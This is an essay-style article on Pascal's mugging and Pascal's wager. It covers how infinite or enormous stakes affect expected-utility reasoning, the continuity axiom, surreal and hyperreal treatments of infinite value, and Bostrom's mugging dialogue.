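# Infinite Disvalue and Pascal's Mugging: Can Agents With Infinite Stakes Be Exploited by Unlikely Claims?

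## Expected utility, infinite value and Pascalian offers

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for money and promises something enormously good in return, or threatens something enormously bad, without giving any evidence that he can do either. His story is almost certainly false, but if the stakes he names are large enough, the standard way of weighing risks favours paying him, because a tiny chance of something vast can outweigh the loss of the money. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2009. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to bet on God.

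The problem looks worst for an agent that assigns infinite disvalue to some outcome, treating it as so bad that no finite good or saving can outweigh it. Hell is the traditional candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, some of Pascal's readers give damnation a value of minus infinity, though others take it to be finite. Another candidate is a universe in which infinitely many people suffer. Such an agent seems willing to pay any price to avert the outcome, and a stranger who found this out might try to take money from it repeatedly.

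### Weighing a bet

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim, from 0 to 1. Its utilities are numbers for how much it values each outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence that the act will lead to that outcome, then adds up the results. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a coin toss in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Heads wins $10, tails costs $1, and each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to the agent. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, which is an average rather than a possible result. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should take the bet, even though it has a 50% chance of losing $1.

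The same calculation applies when success is unlikely. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen compares a charity that will certainly save one life with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so an agent that maximises expected utility and values every life equally gives to the second. But a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten in expectation, so the agent should prefer it to the certain rescue too. Many people who accept the first conclusion are reluctant to accept the second.

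In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for multiplying values by probabilities. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Two of the conditions are that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences are not circular. A third, independence, is that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. The fourth is continuity, which infinite values violate.

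The continuity axiom is the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. If continuity holds, then at some odds she finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If Cardiff's chance in that lottery is 3/4, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

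### What an infinite value does to continuity

Hájek and Jackson replace Cardiff with salvation, Bangkok with $1 and Amsterdam with nothing. If salvation has utility ∞, a lottery with a 1/2 chance of salvation is worth ∞. So is a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance, because multiplying ∞ by any positive number leaves it unchanged. The lottery is therefore better than $1 at any positive chance of salvation and worse at zero, so no mixture of salvation and nothing is exactly as good as $1. This kind of infinity is absorbing, meaning that it stays the same when multiplied by a positive probability or when a finite amount is added or subtracted.

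Infinite disvalue also violates continuity. The axiom implies that an agent should accept some risk of any outcome, however terrible, if the risk is small enough and the gamble otherwise brings some improvement. Many people reject this at first, saying that they would accept no risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing streets occasionally kills people. An agent with infinite disvalue would refuse to cross if crossing carried any chance p of the infinitely bad outcome and staying put carried none, because crossing would be worth p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × 10 = −∞.

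That behaviour is odd, but violating continuity does not settle whether the agent is irrational. Some decision theorists reject the axiom deliberately. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend a lexicographic theory, in which avoiding catastrophe takes absolute priority over ordinary gains, to make the precautionary principle precise. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that where harm comes in degrees, as in public health, the theory makes choices depend on trivial differences; its defenders have replied. A related difficulty for anyone who puts one evil beyond all trade-offs is that nearly every act has at least a slight chance of leading to it.

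### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

How much a stranger can extract from an agent depends on whether the agent's value scale is bounded, unbounded but finite, or infinite. A bounded scale has a maximum and a minimum. Past a certain point, further suffering makes things worse by less and less, and the total never falls below the minimum. On an unbounded scale, every outcome has a finite value, but there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) state this precisely in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*: for any finite payoff and any number n, there is another finite payoff worth more than n times as much. An infinite scale contains at least one outcome that outranks every finite amount.

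Suppose a stranger demands 1 unit of value from an agent and threatens a harm if the agent refuses. The agent's credence that he would carry out the threat is one in a billion. The agent also assumes that complying would remove the danger entirely, which favors the stranger. The illustrative figures below show what this credence implies on each scale.

| Value scale | Harm the stranger names | Expected loss from refusing | Better option |
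|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with a floor at −1,000,000 | At most 1,000,000 | At most 0.001 | Refuse |
| Unbounded | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 | Pay |
| Infinite, with an absorbing ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Pay |

If the agent becomes a million times more doubtful, the stranger has to name a larger harm if the agent's scale is unbounded, but can repeat the same threat if the scale is infinite. The bounded agent is safe only because its floor is high. With a floor at minus one trillion, it would pay too. Kosonen makes the general point that a very distant bound can still yield verdicts that look absurd.

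The continuity axiom excludes infinite utilities, but Hájek and Jackson note that it is consistent with unbounded utility (the middle row). An agent can therefore satisfy the axiom and still be open to muggings that use enormous finite numbers.

The obvious remedy is to set a limit on how bad an outcome can be, but such a limit is hard to justify. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is one, since additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. *On infinite ethics* extends the argument to infinite stakes. Saving a thousand lives matters more than saving a hundred, and saving a million matters more than saving a thousand. Saving infinitely many lives therefore matters at least as much as saving any finite number, and very plausibly more. The agent does not have to believe that it can affect infinitely many people, only to give the idea a credence above zero,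 and if its credence were exactly zero, no future evidence could change its mind.

### Promises, threats and fanaticism

A Pascalian offer is a promise or threat with a tiny probability of being true and stakes large enough to dominate the expected utility calculation. The mugger is the person who makes the offer in order to be paid. The mugger may promise that paying will bring about a vast good, as when Bostrom's mugger offers a fantastic return in exchange for a wallet, or threaten that refusing will bring about a vast harm. An agent could be vulnerable to only one of these forms, since its value scale may be bounded above but not below, or the reverse.

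Suppose the threatened harm is finite. Let q be the agent's credence that the harm will occur if it refuses to pay, r its credence that the harm will occur if it pays, D the size of the harm and c the price. Paying is the better option when (q − r) × D is greater than c. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much paying would reduce the probability of the harm, not just how likely the harm is. If the agent is certain that the mugger is a fraud with no powers, q equals r and paying has no benefit. But if it is only almost certain, q may still be slightly greater than r, and a large enough D can make paying the better option.

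Philosophers call the general attitude behind such payments fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that having that probability of V is better than having v for certain. In Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets against malaria, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be plentiful in the far future. The research has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson considers it the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

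Threats need the mirror image of this definition, which Russell (2021) calls negative fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. It holds that for any finite loss and any non-zero probability, there is some larger finite loss such that suffering the first for certain is better than running that probability of the second. Russell distinguishes these finite trade-offs from properly Pascalian wagers, in which the stakes are infinite. The two are closely related, because if a tiny chance of some finite value V is better than a sure thing, the same chance of something better than every finite value should also be better than that sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas, who call what Wilkinson calls fanaticism "recklessness", accordingly argue that reckless theories are also "infinity-obsessed".

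The converse does not hold, because an agent can be open to mugging without being a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense. It might have bounded values for all finite outcomes and refuse every mugger who names a finite stake, however large, but still treat a single outcome as infinitely bad.

### What it means to be exploited

Exploiting an agent means, roughly, using its own decision rule to make it give up resources for nothing. People who call a Pascalian agent exploitable can mean quite different things.

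The mildest is that the agent hands money to someone who is probably lying. This will usually leave it poorer, as buying insurance usually does. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough that is very likely an allergy. She stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19. She is almost certainly disappointing her mother for no benefit, but she is right to stay away. Hájek and Jackson give a more extreme case, which they credit to Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The odds are terrible, but paying still seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. So an agent's willingness to pay on a tiny chance does not by itself prove it irrational. Defenders of fanaticism likewise regard paying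 the mugger as a good bet that usually fails.

Some of them would add that taking good bets works out well in the long run. Wilkinson sets out the argument that if an agent faces the same gamble often enough, with each run independent of the others, its average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Bradley Monton replies that people live only once, and not for long enough to expect a win at such long odds. Wilkinson accepts that this reply has some force for choices about one's own life, but less where countless people are each making moral choices. The long-run argument faces a further difficulty with muggers, because their claims are hardly independent gambles. If nobody has the powers that muggers claim, an agent who pays a million of them will lose every time.

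A more serious charge is that an adversary can steer the agent. A mugger picks his story to suit his victim, whereas Kayla's virus and the weather over Los Angeles are not attempts to influence anyone. If the mugger knows how the agent weighs chances against stakes, he can look for a claim big enough to produce whatever act he wants, and making the claim takes him no effort. He could ask for money, but he could as easily ask the agent to break a promise or hurt somebody. Such an agent may choose correctly by its own standards each time and still let other people decide what it does with its life.

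The strictest charge is that the agent will accept a sure loss, meaning a set of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it worse off by its own standards whatever happens. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, it swaps A for B and B for C, then pays a small sum to swap C for A. It ends up with what it had at the start, minus the money, whatever the facts are. A single payment to a mugger is not a sure loss, because in the unlikely event that he is telling the truth, the agent that pays ends up far better off than the agent that refuses. Kosonen does describe a money pump against certain fanatical agents, who pay $50 to keep a gamble they could have kept for free, but it relies on a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes and involves no deception.

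An agent with infinite stakes therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether a stranger can exploit it, and if so, in which of these ways. The second is whether it should act on the stranger's offer after weighing the chance that he is lying.

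## Pascal's wager: what an infinite value does to a choice

Pascal's wager is the simplest Pascalian offer to calculate, with two acts, two possible states of the world and a single infinite value. It comes from the *Pensées*, his unfinished notes. He thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, yet everyone has to live one way or the other. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) interprets wagering for God as taking up a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. Anything else counts as wagering against God. The agent is in much the same position as a mugger's victim, weighing a certain worldly loss against an unlikely infinite reward.

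### Two acts and one infinite number

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values, and their exact sizes make no difference to the argument. Let p be the agent's credence that God exists. The expected utilities are:

- Wagering for God: (p × ∞) + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞
- Wagering against God: (p × f₂) + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

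Suppose a doubter gives God's existence a credence of one in a thousand. She values a worldly life at 100 if there is no God and 50 if there is one, and a devout life at 80 if there is no God and ∞ if there is one. Wagering against God is then worth 0.05 + 99.9 = 99.95, and wagering for God is worth 0.001 × ∞ + 79.92 = ∞. If rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, she should wager for God, even if her credence is one in a trillion.

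The only people who can escape the wager's conclusion are those whose credence in God is zero or infinitesimal. A credence of exactly zero is enough because decision theorists usually count ∞ × 0 as 0. An infinitesimal credence, meaning one above zero but smaller than every positive real number, may also be enough. Hájek credits Pascal with seeing this long before mathematicians made the idea of infinitesimals rigorous, since Pascal specified "a finite number of chances of loss" against the chance of gain.

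### Tossing a coin for salvation

Even critics of the wager, including J. L. Mackie and Ian Hacking, accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises. Hájek argues that it does not, building on points that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s.

Suppose the doubter tosses a fair coin, planning to wager for God on heads and against God on tails. The expected utility of this plan is (½ × ∞) + (½ × 99.95) = ∞. She has halved her chance of salvation, yet the plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. She could also wager for God only if a die lands six, only if her lottery ticket wins, or only if she sees a meteor tunnel through the side of a mountain. Decision theorists call these plans mixed strategies, and all of them have an expected utility of ∞.

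Hájek extends the point to everything else she might do. If she forgets about the wager and goes for a beer, she may still end up devout one day, and any positive chance of that multiplied by ∞ is ∞. The same is true if she takes up devil worship, since she might not keep it up. Hájek supports this with regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to contradictions. A future conversion is not a contradiction, so she must give it some positive credence. The argument also works without the principle, as long as she does give her own conversion some positive credence. Every act then has the same expected utility, so she cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

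According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley Monton answers this objection by arguing that if the coin lands tails, the doubter is back where she started, so whatever made it rational to toss the coin makes it rational to toss it again. Sooner or later it will land heads and she will wager for God. Robertson replies that whether she ever wagers for God depends on her strategy. If she rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, wagering for God only when one of them lands on 1, the chance that she ever does so is only 1/2. Easwaran and Monton answer that an idealised agent could make uncountably many rolls and so would be certain to wager for God, and that a real agent should do what the idealised one would end up doing. But Monton's argument assumes that after tails the doubter's prospects are merely finite. This seems to conflict with his next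 step, in which she tosses again and so still has a chance of salvation. Hájek thinks her expected utility is infinite whichever way the coin lands.

George Schlesinger's more direct remedy is that when several acts have infinite expected utility, the agent should choose the one most likely to win the prize. This rules out the coin and the beer, and Hájek finds it plausible, but it adds a premise that Pascal never stated. Hájek and Jackson add that it is unclear which options the rule should compare. If a person cannot simply decide to wager for God, her options may be trying to wager, intending to wager, or something else, and it is not obvious which is most likely to succeed.

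### Infinite disvalue and the indifferent agent

The same arithmetic applies to infinite disvalue. Suppose a stranger demands a payment c and threatens to make infinitely many people suffer. If the agent is certain that paying would remove the danger, it should pay, as in the earlier comparison of value scales. But it can hardly be certain of that, because the stranger might break his word, or something unrelated to him might cause the same suffering.

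As before, let q and r be the agent's credences that the harm will occur if it refuses and if it pays, now with both above zero. Then:

- Refusing: q × (−∞) + (1 − q) × 0 = −∞
- Paying: r × (−∞) + (1 − r) × (−c) = −∞

The two options tie even if q is one half and r is one in a billion. The agent therefore has no reason to pay this stranger, or anyone else, to make infinite suffering less likely. Only an act that reduces the probability to exactly zero could improve its position, and regularity implies that no such act exists. This also changes the verdict on crossing the street for a $10 bill, because crossing and staying put tie if staying put carries any risk at all.

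This protects the agent from a mugger's argument, but it also leaves the agent absurdly indifferent between preventing a famine and causing one. Because −∞ − c is still −∞, the agent has no more reason to refuse the mugger than to pay, and it would have no reason to keep its savings if someone simply asked for them. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, about half of such requests will succeed.

The agent might try to break the tie by comparing outcomes state by state. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes three coin tosses that all yield infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first yields nothing, the second yields 10,000 and the third loses 10,000. All three have an expected utility of ∞, but the second is clearly the best because it is never worse than the others and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, the agent should keep its money when paying would make no difference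 to whether the suffering occurs. But if paying would prevent the suffering in some states, however improbable, this reasoning does not help, because neither option is at least as good as the other in every state.

A version of Schlesinger's rule for harms would settle those cases: choose whichever act makes the infinite harm least likely. But an agent that followed it would pay any amount whenever r is less than q, which is what the mugger wants.

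### When heaven and hell are both possible

If an agent thinks that an infinite good and an infinite evil are both possible, its calculation contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Suppose it equaled a finite number x. Adding 1 to ∞ leaves it unchanged, so (∞ + 1) − ∞ would equal x. But it would also have to equal x + 1, which is impossible. Choosing ∞ or −∞ as the answer would be arbitrary, because the good and the evil enter the sum symmetrically.

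Chen and Rubio illustrate the problem with a coin that brings infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails. A coin biased nine to one towards heads seems obviously better than a fair one, and a fair one obviously better than a coin biased nine to one towards tails. But the expected utility is ∞ − ∞ in all three cases, which is undefined, so the theory cannot rank them. This is worse than a tie, which would at least permit either option.

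An agent that decides infinite values make no sense still faces the problem unless it is completely certain that they don't. If it gives even a one-in-a-million credence to Pascal's table being correct, multiplying that credence by ∞ still gives ∞. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

The many-gods objection further complicates the wager, because Pascal considered only one God, who either exists or does not. Denis Diderot replied in the eighteenth century that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". The column for "God does not exist" therefore has to be divided among other possible gods, who may punish the people Pascal's God rewards. James Cargile illustrated how many gods are possible by imagining a different one for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

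Chen and Rubio work through a small example. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everybody. Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else, including the people who worship him. If there is no god, every way of life is worth 100. With ordinary infinities, the table is:

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ∞ | ∞ | −∞ | 100 |
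| Worship Athena | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ | 100 |
| Worship Apollo | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ | 100 |
| Worship nobody | −∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 100 |

Every row contains both infinities, so if the agent gives each god some credence, none of the four options has an expected utility.

Pascal's defenders usually respond that some gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan dismisses invented gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis and therefore the most probable. James Franklin says that Pascal was writing for Parisians of 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that they knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism. Whoever is right, differences in probability cannot affect the choice if ∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still ∞. The defenders need a kind of infinity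 that gets smaller when multiplied by a smaller probability.

### Making a larger chance worth more

A 0.9 chance of salvation seems obviously better than a 0.1 chance. Hájek and Jackson point out that probability ought to matter more here than in ordinary choices, since the stakes are so much higher. Several repairs to the wager get this right by using a graded infinity, an infinite quantity whose half is less than the whole. The infinite numbers that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century are unsuitable, because his cardinals are as absorbing as ∞ and the sum of two of his ordinals can depend on their order.

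Paul Bartha's solution is to compare acts in pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the agent prefers one act to another if the ratio of their utilities, suitably defined, is greater than 1. Measured from a baseline of getting nothing, certain salvation has a ratio of 2 to a half chance of salvation, so it is better than tossing a coin for it. Any real chance of salvation has an infinite ratio to a dollar, so Pascal's conclusion still holds. But an act now has value only relative to something else, so it has no expected utility of its own to maximise, and the standard rule of choice has to be replaced.

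Bartha has also applied his ratios to the many-gods objection. He treats the wager as a series of decisions, in which the agent revises its credence in each god in proportion to how choiceworthy that god appeared in the previous round. He accepts only credences that remain stable under this process, and shows that some do, which partly vindicates Pascal. The procedure is a strange way to form beliefs, because how choiceworthy a god appears depends partly on the reward, and the size of a reward is not evidence that anyone will receive it.

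### Surreal utilities

The surreal numbers, which John Conway devised in the 1970s, let the agent keep calculating expected utilities in the usual way. Conway built each number from two sets of earlier numbers, so that it lies between the members of the left set and those of the right. Two empty sets give 0, and a left set containing only 0 with an empty right set gives 1. After infinitely many steps, the left set can contain all the whole numbers, and with nothing on the right this gives ω, which is larger than all of them. The infinitesimal 1/ω appears at the same stage, and further steps produce ω − 1, ω/2 and ω². All these numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, ω/2 is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

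Hájek used these numbers to reformulate the wager. If salvation is worth ω and p is a positive real number, wagering for God is worth pω + (1 − p)f₁, which is still more than any finite amount. The doubter's coin toss is now worth only about half of this. In general, the more likely a plan is to end in her wagering for God, the better it is.

Chen and Rubio turn the idea into a general decision theory. They prove a surreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with a continuity axiom that allows infinitesimal probabilities. If salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, a lottery that gives salvation with probability 1/ω and otherwise nothing is exactly as good as the dollar, whereas no real-valued probability would make the two equal.

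The theory can also be applied to the many-gods example. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god. Worshipping Zeus is worth (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1)ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10. Worshipping nobody is worth −0.1ω + 10, and worshipping Athena or Apollo is worth −0.3ω + 10, so Zeus is the best choice. If the credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order, worshipping nobody is best, at 0.3ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that infinite values are coherent but that Pascal's argument fails to do what he wanted, because the right choice depends on the evidence for each god.

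If salvation is worth ω and an agent's credence in it is 1/ω, the prospect is worth ω × 1/ω = 1, so a modest worldly gain could outweigh it. An agent might therefore be able to dismiss an infinite claim without declaring it impossible, but only if the infinitesimal credence is small enough. Hájek notes that a larger infinitesimal such as 1/√ω still leaves an infinite expected value of √ω. It is also hard to see how an agent would arrive at an infinitesimal credence. Chen and Rubio imagine a man named Blaise who will not sell his ticket to salvation at any price until so much evidence against it accumulates that he will accept a finite sum. But if Blaise starts with an ordinary credence, he would need infinitely strong evidence to reach an infinitesimal one, because evidence of any finite strength leaves him with an ordinary credence, though perhaps a very small one.

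Hájek mainly objects that the surreal wager abandons Pascal's idea of salvation. Pascal thought that nothing could be better than salvation and that adding one to infinity does not increase it. But if salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 would be better, and ω² would be infinitely many times better. Hájek presents this as a dilemma for every version of the wager. If adding to infinity or multiplying it by a positive finite number leaves it unchanged, then tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering for God. If both operations can change it, salvation is no longer the best possible thing.

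Chen and Rubio reply that the numbers only represent an agent's preferences. If an agent values an apple at 1 and salvation at ω, a scale that puts them at ω and ω² describes its preferences equally well. So there can be a number larger than ω without there being a reward better than salvation. They also doubt that salvation without an apple is as good as salvation with one. In any case, Hájek's complaint has little force against an agent that cares about infinite suffering. Such an agent has no theological reason to think that the suffering could not be worse, and another victim surely does make things worse.

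Chen and Rubio confine surreal decision theory to problems with finitely many possible states, because the mathematics of infinite surreal sums is unfinished. They also admit an exception to one of its advantages, that finite bribes cannot change a choice between infinite goods. In their example, Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Wagering on Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no finite amount of money could induce her to switch. But if her credences differed by only 1/ω, the advantage would be worth 1, and a small bribe could change her choice. Hájek describes a two-part scale that avoids this problem. The agent compares the chances of salvation first and considers worldly goods only if those chances are equal, so even an infinitesimal difference outweighs any bribe.

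### Ord's hyperreal sums

Surreal decision theory can work with a given infinite value, but it does not determine which infinite number an agent should assign to an eternity of happiness or misery. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) calculates such numbers by adding up finite parts. He uses the hyperreal numbers, another system that contains infinite and infinitesimal quantities.

A hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers, and Ord's ω corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. He values an endless life by its running totals of happiness. At one unit a day, these totals are also 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the life is worth ω. At two units a day, it is worth 2ω. If the first day has no happiness and every later day has one unit, the life is worth ω − 1. Endless misery at one unit a day is worth −ω, and removing the first day's misery raises that value by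 exactly 1.

Probabilities then work as they do for finite values. If heaven is worth kω and the agent's credence in it is p, the wager is worth pkω. Doubling either the reward or the probability doubles the expected value. Ord criticises Hájek's argument that a one-in-a-million chance of being offered the wager is as good as the wager itself. That argument holds for ∞ but not for hyperreal values. Hájek would accept the arithmetic, since he made the same point about surreal numbers. They disagree about what "infinite" should mean. Ord suggests that "infinitely valuable" should usually mean only that something's value exceeds every finite amount, which leaves open how it compares with other infinite values.

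Like the surreal theory, this one violates the ordinary continuity axiom unless the axiom is rewritten to allow infinitesimal probabilities. Ord also has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit, and some sums have no determinate value. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Turning these into a hyperreal number requires deciding which infinite sets of positions in the sequence count as "large". The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions do, and −ω/2 if the even positions do. The full rule for making such decisions is called an ultrafilter, and nobody can write down a [particular] one that works. Ord prefers to accept a claim as definitely true only if it holds on every permissible choice, so whether this sum is positive or negative has no definite answer.

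Ord's method has a more serious problem for an agent worried about infinitely many people suffering. It depends on the order in which values are added, and people do not come in an order. Ord cannot see how to apply it to a bare collection of people, so he considers value spread through space and adds it up inside a sphere that grows from a central point. But most physicists do not think the universe has a privileged centre. He can therefore assign a value to one person's endless torment more easily than to the misery of an infinite population.

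### What a mugger can do with a graded infinity

Under all these repairs, the agent prefers a smaller chance of infinite suffering to a larger one. This is better than indifference because the agent can act sensibly on evidence about real dangers, but a mugger could also exploit it. If the agent believes that paying would reduce the probability of infinite suffering by any real amount, even one part in a trillion, the reduction is worth more to it than any finite price, though an opposite story from another stranger could cancel that reduction.

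Chen and Rubio emphasise that nobody can pay Theresa to abandon Odin. But the same advantage of 0.2ω that rules out bribing her would also lead her to pay any finite fee the priests of Odin named, if they could convince her that salvation depended on it.

Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, since it ranks any real chance of an infinite good above every finite good. He doubts that changing how we value infinite outcomes would solve this, because very large finite values cause similar trouble. His best guess is that morality can demand only so much, so a person is sometimes permitted to choose the worse option. An agent might then be permitted to refuse the mugger, but paying would still be better.

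The trouble with finite values also arises in Pascal's case. Hájek observes that only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so among those with a positive, non-infinitesimal credence in God, someone has the lowest credence. A large enough finite reward would make wagering for God the better bet even for them. If the lowest credence is one in a billion, and the person values the other outcomes as the doubter did, a reward of just over 20 billion would be enough.

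## Bostrom's mugger: a promise enlarged until it outweighs the doubt

Finite rewards are also enough in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by Bostrom (2009). A thief meets Pascal in a dark alley and talks him into handing over his wallet without mentioning heaven or hell.

### The dialogue

The mugger starts by threatening to shoot Pascal, but he has forgotten his gun. He then offers to bring Pascal double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines this offer and another of ten times the value. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. At those odds, the offer's expected value would be twice what Pascal gives up.

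Pascal has a good answer to this. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise to come back with 100. He thinks the man is much less likely to come back with 20,000, and he doubts that the man has that much money.

The mugger then changes what he is promising. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures it in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and says that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger now claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", whose magic can produce any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion,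 or 10⁻¹⁶.

Pascal and the mugger count the 10 livres as worth one happy day, or 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1, so Pascal would break even. The mugger instead promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100, leaving a surplus of 99 after subtracting the 1 unit Pascal gives up. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics.

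Pascal's last doubt comes from critics of his wager, who have made him wonder whether he is confused about infinite values, or whether such values exist at all. The mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

With that assurance, the mugger avoids every objection that depends on the arithmetic of ∞. A person who thinks infinite value is nonsense still has to deal with 10¹⁸, which is an ordinary number. The mugger says it helps that Pascal is not averse to risk and does not discount the future, but that he could manage without this. Suppose that extra days were worth less and less to Pascal, so that m happy days had a utility of √m. The promise of 10¹⁸ days would then be worth only 10⁹ units, which is negligible at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. But the mugger could promise 10³⁶ days, and the expected value would be 100 units again. Only a ceiling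 on utility would stop him, and at this credence it would have to be no higher than 10¹⁶ units.

### Hearing the odds before naming the prize

When the offer was in livres, Pascal gave a credence for one sum and refused to apply it to a larger one. The mugger wins by asking about "any promise" instead, which gets Pascal to give a single credence in advance for every prize the mugger might name. The mugger then picks a number large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt. If Pascal had said 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the mugger could have promised 10¹⁰² days.

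In *Counting on numbers*, a reply in the same journal issue, Baumann (2009) compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a second version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The two games are equivalent, and Pascal goes first when he tells the mugger "one in n". Baumann also points out that the mugger never objected when Pascal lowered his odds for the 20,000 livres.

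He replies that Pascal should keep lowering them. The probability that the mugger will pay depends on how much he has promised, so Pascal should wait for the offer before stating his credence. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection in logical terms, using a mugger who threatens harm. For every credence above zero, there is a stake large enough to outweigh it, but the post argues that the credence should be a function of the stake. The mugger therefore has to find a stake that outweighs Pascal's credence in that stake, and there may not be one.

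### How fast credence has to fall

Pascal may have reason to pay even if he finds larger promises less credible. Let p(m) be his credence that he will receive m happy days if the mugger promises them. The wallet is worth 1 unit, so he has reason to pay whenever p(m) × m exceeds 1. To avoid this for every promise, his credence must be at most one in a million for a million days, one in a billion for a billion days, and so on without end. The table compares three invented rules for lowering his credence as the promise grows.

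| Credence in a promise of m days | Expected value of 100 days | Expected value of 1 million days | Expected value of 10 billion days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1,000√m) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/(10m) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/m² | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 |

Under the first rule, Pascal's doubt grows with every increase in the promise, but too slowly, and he starts paying once the promise passes a million days. The other two rules protect him. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern.net, makes the same distinction. The mugger can always find an offer that works if credence falls more slowly than the prize grows. An agent whose credence falls at least as fast as the prize grows will reject the larger offers if it rejects a small one.

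The essay prefers the middle rule, in which credence falls in exact proportion as the promised reward grows. Suppose a mugger asks for a penny instead of $20, promises a proportionally smaller reward, and says he will repeat the request 1,999 times. An agent whose credence falls faster than the reward grows might accept every penny deal but refuse the $20 deal, although the totals are the same. This argument isn't decisive, because an agent that knows the other requests are coming can assess them all as one large promise. The essay also admits that exact proportion is odd, because it means Pascal expects the same return from every promise, though a man's credibility presumably drops sharply once he promises more money than exists.

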